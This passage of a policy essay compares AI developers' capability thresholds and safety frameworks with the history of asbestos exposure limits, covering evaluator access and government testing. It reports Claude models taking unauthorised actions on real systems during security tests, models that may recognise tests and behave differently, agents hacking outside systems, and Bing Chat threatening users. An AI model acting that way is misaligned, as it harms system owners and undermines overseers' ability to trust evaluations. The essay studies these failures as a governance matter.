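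In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical-level ability in cyberattacks for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its staff had reached this conclusion the previous night, after a few days of tests. The announcement supports the developers' claim that testing catches dangerous abilities before customers get the model. But it also means that Astra may already have had the ability by the time OpenAI reached this conclusion, although the company's own framework calls for safeguards during development.

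Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a similar sequence. In the September 2025 version, the company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its staff run "early warning" tests with an alert set below each level to give themselves time to prepare. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, they write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body inside the company decides whether to accept it. At all three companies, employees or directors judge whether the company's own safeguards are adequate.

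### How firm the promises are

Developers say their system is reliable because they set thresholds before a capability arrives, repeat the tests as models improve, and strengthen safeguards when something goes wrong. Readers can check part of this claim against Anthropic's published log of changes to its policy.

Anthropic set the threshold for its stronger biological safeguards in its first policy, published in September 2023, well before it applied them. It has been less consistent about tests. It had committed to defining the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, but dropped this commitment in March 2025 because models did not gain abilities in neat groups. It revised the threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely, and the threshold for automated AI research in July.

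That research threshold had already become hard to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling that out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. As a precaution, it published an extra report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work.

The log also shows how Anthropic responded to its own lapses. In 2024 it admitted four from the policy's first year.

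- It had finished one round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.
- One set of tests was not designed to show the required margin, a sixfold increase in scale, between the tested model and the danger level.

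Anthropic judged that each lapse had posed minimal risk. It began to track missing techniques systematically, which is an improvement, but in the other two cases it relaxed the rule it had broken. After the late tests, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that a short interval produced rushed tests. It also dropped the requirement for the missing margin, saying that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably.

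The largest change came in February 2026. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards, though the company could use interim measures for a time. Anthropic had committed to this whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with the present division between its own plans and recommendations for everyone, saying it had learned from the old policy's benefits and shortcomings. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

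The argument is plausible, but it makes the most important promise conditional. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its rivals, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant rival has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither condition holds if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too.

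Anthropic has since put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions put the company at a disadvantage and are good evidence that a developer can hold back, but Anthropic made them voluntarily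 and can choose to reverse them.

### What went wrong in 2026

Nobody can directly measure whether the biological safeguards work, because attacks are so rare that a year without one proves little. The best substitute is to attack the filters deliberately. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system the company built to do this. The company aimed for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of outsiders who had tried to defeat its biological weapons filters for rewards between April and September 2026, and it declared the goal met in October, nearly three months early. Finding more weaknesses lets the company repair more of them, but the result does not show how many remain, and Anthropic itself made the comparison.

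Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were undergoing security tests and should not have been able to reach the internet, but a configuration error in an outside party's test environment let them do so.

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its security testing of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. A configuration error therefore cannot explain the incident. Anthropic began an in-depth analysis of all these incidents and planned an independent review with an outside evaluator.

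In fairness to the frameworks, none of this involved weapons, and in every case the testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking that a customer's version of Claude would have had. But testers must remove the safeguards to learn what a model can do, so somebody has to run the dangerous version before anyone can decide how to protect the public from it. At that stage containment depends on the test environment and the model's own restraint, and both failed. Anthropic traced the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models but had not removed them.

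OpenAI's executives similarly dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report cited in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Testing a finished model shortly before release would not have prevented this kind of failure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that one such episode, the Hugging Face incident, happened much earlier in development.

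### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the frameworks, compare successive versions and try to defeat the filters on a released model, but outsiders usually cannot run an unreleased model or see the full results behind a company's decision. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of this information is commercially sensitive and some would help malicious actors. The second reason is especially strong for biological weapons, since a detailed account of what a model can do would be useful to someone seeking its help.

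In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

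This kind of access has already produced criticism that a company might not have published itself. Also in October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its own AI agents. But even an evaluator with full access can get a misleading result if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

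Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also writes that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

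The point about authority is the most serious, because METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. METR can still put some pressure on the company by embarrassing it, because Anthropic's rules for formal reviews let an outside reviewer publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about the company's conduct.

Evaluators are paid in different ways. Taxpayers fund the British institute and its American counterpart. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. Accenture is a commercial partner of Anthropic and helps other businesses adopt Claude. Apollo Research, which argues for embedded evaluators, says it is preparing to become one and also offers a monitoring product, so it stands to gain if companies accept its argument. Anthropic bars outside reviewers with a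 financial interest in the company, and says in its policy that they should not be teams whose revenue depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. An organisation that earned half its income from AI developers could pass that test.

### Government access before release

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the U.S. Commerce Department reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May to test their models. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that developers send early versions to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose testers may receive them with the safeguards weakened or removed.

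In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. Leading developers reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes discontent among those outside the main group. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the administration has no plans to publish the framework and that only selected companies know its details. As far as outsiders can tell, companies that decline to join have no obligations under the framework, and the public cannot find out what participants have agreed to do.

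Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted the executive order to go further than a voluntary arrangement and require tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Basu writes that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". In his November essay, he proposes a federal law, which Congress has not passed, that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast companies may use AI to improve AI.

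## Where the comparison between asbestos and AI holds and where it fails

Several people have compared AI with asbestos, mostly to warn that it will be hard to remove. HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare* reports a talk in which Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said that machine learning turns up everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it. He thought it might have "latent bad effects" that people regret only when it is too late to remove it all. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), he also said that AI, like asbestos, is extremely useful, and called himself an optimist.

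The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow uses the image more angrily. His blog post *AI can't do your job* (Pluralistic, 2025) likens the use of error-prone AI in the US government to filling its walls with asbestos. Wilkins, in *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*, quotes a later essay: "AI is the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society". Doctorow means that employers are replacing people with software that can't do their jobs, and that the workers will be gone when the software companies fail. He dismisses the idea that AI will become superintelligent, so his remark does not support the fear that dangerous abilities will escape their safeguards.

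*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, industrial chemicals that persist in water and blood. DuPont's toxicologists found signs of harm in rats around 1961, and the company suppressed the evidence. The essay is mainly about how risk is measured. In the 1970s, American agencies drew very different risk estimates for asbestos and other substances from the same studies because they made different assumptions. A 1983 National Academy of Sciences report recommended separating the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk to accept. The essay argues that AI developers blur the two, since outsiders often can't tell whether the choice of test guaranteed that a model would pass.

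Researchers who study AI governance more often look to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes. No published work appears to compare capability thresholds with workplace exposure limits. The closest may be *Levels of safety for AI and other technologies*, which describes the view that AI is reasonably safe to develop if a few companies control it carefully and give access only through an online service. That view is close to the doctrine of controlled use. The comparison below is therefore original analysis that other researchers have not yet had the chance to dispute in print.

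### Consensus as a test

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

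*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, reports a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because a person can want regulation and still want America to win the race.

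The statement reverses the burden of proof that applied to asbestos. ACGIH's limit stood until critics could show that it was unsafe, and it remained in place for ten years after experts broadly agreed in 1964 that asbestos causes lung cancer. If governments in 1946 had demanded broad agreement that 5 mppcf was safe, they would have had trouble finding it, because the most thorough investigators had refused in 1935 to name a safe concentration.

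A consensus requirement protects the status quo. In 2025, six countries were enough to keep chrysotile off the Rotterdam Convention's list. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries exploited this protection by calling for more evidence before anyone acted. The paper quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and it identifies similar language in recent arguments against regulating AI.

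The asbestos record also shows how easily people can mistake a limit's wide use for consensus, since every government that copied ACGIH's limit relied on the same 1938 survey. Experts can also agree because they have not seen the evidence. Doctors who discussed chrysotile in 1950 did not know about Gardner's mouse experiments. The statement's test would work only if the scientists examined the evidence independently and saw what developers have not published.

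*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reports that Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, objected most strongly to a prohibition "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. The essay supports the statement but agrees that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe. Asbestos is an example of the same difficulty, since after eight decades of limits nobody has shown that a career of exposure at 0.1 f/cc is harmless. The Delaney Clause of 1958, an absolute rule in American food law, forbade any additive that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. Critics said that ignoring dose led to overreactions such as a ban on artificial sweeteners.

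Scientists could therefore agree only that the remaining risk is small, and someone would still have to decide whether it is small enough. The statement's second condition gives the public a say in that decision. In Britain, a society of mostly industry physicians and scientists accepted a 1% risk of asbestosis on behalf of other people. Khlaaf and Myers West write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that governments have not agreed on tolerable levels of AI risk and that the choice needs democratic deliberation. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

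Asbestos is a poor guide to how a ban on superintelligence would work. France lost no military or strategic advantage when it banned chrysotile while India went on making asbestos roof sheets. A country that stops developing superintelligence may fear a rival that continues, and Ball thinks a global body strong enough to stop everyone would itself be dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes legal caps on computing power, which he thinks governments could enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning powerful systems that do not combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence.

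In Aguirre's argument, Tool AI has the role that cellulose and sheet metal have in the case against asbestos. Britain and Japan gave up most of their asbestos before they fully banned it, which showed that those substitutes worked. No country has shown this for Tool AI. When world leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for restraint in the race to superintelligence, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call but said that the situation required practical solutions.

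### A limit for one harm

ACGIH designed its limit to prevent asbestosis and kept it for 19 years after Doll had shown that asbestos workers were dying of lung cancer. AI developers' frameworks concentrate on a few catastrophic risks, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) argues that Anthropic's safety levels could miss a catastrophe that a model contributed to only indirectly or that many models caused together.

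An exposure limit does not restrict how many people breathe the dust, and a limit on how often each copy of a model causes harm would not restrict how many copies run. Suppose a million copies are running and each does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 days (invented figures). That is ten harmful events a day. If the next model is ten times safer but people run 100 times as many copies, there will be 100 a day, even though the new model does better on every test.

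Other harms may build up slowly. According to the essay on forever chemicals, people notice when a hiring program rejects an applicant outright but may not notice when one always ranks certain applicants a little lower.

Developers can reply that a framework for catastrophes does not imply that other harms are unimportant, and that other laws cover discrimination. Their better answer is that they revise their thresholds. ACGIH failed mainly because it did not change its exposure limit after evidence of the second harm was published, whereas Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in 2026 alone. The revisions are an advantage, though they do not always make the rules stricter. Anthropic's protections for customers also did not prevent its models from hacking without authorisation during testing.

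A capability threshold also doesn't limit what a model can do in the way that an exposure limit caps what a worker breathes. A model that crosses the threshold can stay on sale with stronger protections. The closer counterpart of 5 mppcf is the developer's judgement that those protections are sufficient, which isn't expressed as a number. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that US aviation regulators limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and that experts find it hard to set anything similar for AI. OSHA could at least tell workers that 0.1 f/cc left a risk of 3.4 cancer deaths in 1,000, and its critics could dispute the calculation.

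A numerical measure can still be a poor one. Impingers counted all dust, although the danger came from fibres. AI tests can have a similar fault. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly measured a model's general ability.

### Evidence from the makers

Asbestos companies paid for much of the research on their product and decided what some of the researchers could publish. AI companies run most of the tests on their unreleased models, write the reports and judge the results. Casper and colleagues describe an early example from February 2023, when users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report that would have let other researchers learn from it.

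AI developers nevertheless disclose far more than Johns-Manville did. Anthropic has published its lapses from its own policy, and its leaders often warn about what their products could do. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) treats such warnings as a strategy. Cigarette executives meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. That could draw attention away from harms that are already happening, but a company that has warned of a danger will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew about it.

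A company may also say different things to different audiences. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. A page on its website, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, criticises Amodei for comparing AI models with cars and airplanes before Congress although he thinks AI has a 10 to 25% chance of causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe. It also credits him with saying clearly that there are dangers.

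A company that discloses some failures has not necessarily disclosed them all. In 1951 the Saranac Laboratory published its findings on scarring but left out the tumours, and readers could not tell. The best protection is for outsiders to produce evidence themselves. Selikoff could do this in 1964 because he had a union's membership records and did not need a company's. Anyone can likewise test a released AI model now, and the British institute reported the Mythos 5 incident from its own testing. Outsiders can do much less with a model that a company uses only internally.

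### People who have to follow the rules

Controls worked best in asbestos factories and worst on building sites, where manufacturers had no say in how a roofer used a grinder. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, argues that many approaches to AI safety similarly leave the problem to front-line developers or to the people who use the tools.

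A company that runs its AI model on its own computers is in a much stronger position to control use than an asbestos company, because it can check every request, block some of them and close an account within minutes. Canada told the WTO that asbestos manufacturers would visit and monitor their customers, and the panel's experts knew of no precedent for this. This difference is the best argument that containment of AI could succeed where controlled use of asbestos did not.

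Controlled use no longer applies once someone publishes or steals a model's weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are out. Copied weights are outside the developer's control, as an asbestos roof sheet is outside the manufacturer's control after it leaves the factory, but anyone who has the weights can also copy them again for almost nothing.

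AI safeguards also have to withstand people who want to defeat them. A builder who sawed insulation board without a mask was careless or did not know it contained asbestos, but he did not want to breathe the dust. Someone trying to make a weapon will look for a phrasing that gets past the filter, and can share it. A control that fails by accident one time in 1,000 may fail every time for someone who has learned how to get past it.

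### When a failure shows

Asbestos cancers took decades to appear, so the workers whose deaths showed that a limit was too high had already breathed the dust. Many AI failures appear within days. Users found Bing Chat's worst behaviour soon after its release, for example. Developers can also change a model and repeat a test the same day, whereas hygienists had no quick way to test whether cleaner air prevented cancer. If ACGIH had received evidence as fast as AI developers can, it would have found it much harder to defend the same limit for 28 years.

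Fast feedback helps only with failures that happen often enough to see. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that these successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle that failed on 28% of its flights would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty. A few years without an AI-assisted biological attack are similarly weak evidence. Repeated tests can also mislead because an AI model, unlike an asbestos fibre, can detect a test and behave differently.

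The danger from AI also changes over time, unlike the danger from asbestos. Chrysotile from 1930 is the same mineral as chrysotile today, so 90 years of studies still apply. According to the forever-chemicals essay, minor changes to an AI model can meaningfully alter how safe it is. Developers can therefore train a dangerous tendency out of a model, while manufacturers could not remove the danger from asbestos. But evidence about one model goes out of date when the next is released. Kroll and colleagues describe how relying on evidence from an earlier version failed at Boeing, which argued that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The two versions differed in ways that the company did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An AI safeguard could be adequate when a company adopts it and inadequate a year later, whereas ACGIH's asbestos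 limit was as wrong in 1946 as in 1970.

### Getting it out again

Zittrain and Doctorow chose asbestos because of what happens after it is installed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the general problem the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, the technology is so embedded that changing course is costly and disruptive.

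Software is easier to remove than insulation board. A company can switch off a faulty model that it hosts everywhere at once, and nobody needs protective equipment to do it. Published weights are again an exception, since no recall can reach every copy. The way people reorganise their work around AI may also be hard to undo. A hospital that no longer trains staff to do a task by hand can't restore the skill by switching the software off, whether the software works well or badly. This reorganisation takes time, though, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, which would leave time to notice problems.

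### A harm that cannot be repeated

Asbestos deaths happened one at a time, which made the danger easy to miss but left people able to respond. Governments lowered their limits, then banned the mineral, and British deaths are now falling. The worst AI harms might leave people no chance to respond. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* compares AI with nuclear technology because both have "one-way doors", which for AI include autonomous agents that act against people's wishes. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*).

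If AI could cause a sudden, irreversible catastrophe, the asbestos record is too reassuring. The remedy that eventually worked for asbestos was to count the dead and tighten the rule, but a safeguard against a sudden catastrophe has to be good enough the first time. However, asbestos deaths are documented, and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of this kind. Kroll and colleagues reject the whole question of existential risk from AI and think it distracts from how accidents arise in real organisations. People who share their view will find the slow parts of the asbestos story more relevant than the irreversible parts, which are hypothetical for AI.

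### A case chosen because it failed

The failure of the asbestos limit does not show how often exposure limits fail. ACGIH's list covered roughly 600 substances by 1986, and anyone who wants to discredit containment will be tempted to pick asbestos because its limit failed so badly. Some of the other limits probably protect people well, such as the one for vinyl chloride, which is a danger mainly in a small number of plants that inspectors can visit.

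Adding more disasters does not solve this. Kroll and colleagues examine many, and Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, recommends *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European collection of cases in which people misused or neglected precaution. Its editors chose those cases because something had gone wrong. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* has the opposite bias. It studies nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and its stated aim is to learn from the risk management that made technologies like nuclear energy and aviation so safe. Someone who read only that comparison would overestimate how often controls succeed.

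A single case can still show how a limit fails, and each step in that failure can be compared directly with AI. Even without a failure rate, we can ask whether a developer controls the evidence about its own model, or whether its safeguards depend on people it can't supervise. Where the answer is no, as for an AI model that never leaves the company's computers, the asbestos case is weak evidence on that point. The stakes also matter. If only one limit in 100 failed as the asbestos limit did, that would be a good record for industrial chemicals but an alarming one for a technology whose worst failure might be irreversible.

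The asbestos literature does contain something closer to a rate, the German finding that fewer than a tenth of 150 workplace limits had sufficient support. That measures how often the evidence was thin, but a poorly supported limit may still be low enough to protect workers. A historian could get nearer by counting how many of the limits on ACGIH's 1946 list later proved too high. Even that rate would apply to industrial chemicals, whose hazards, unlike those of AI, do not change from one year's product to the next.
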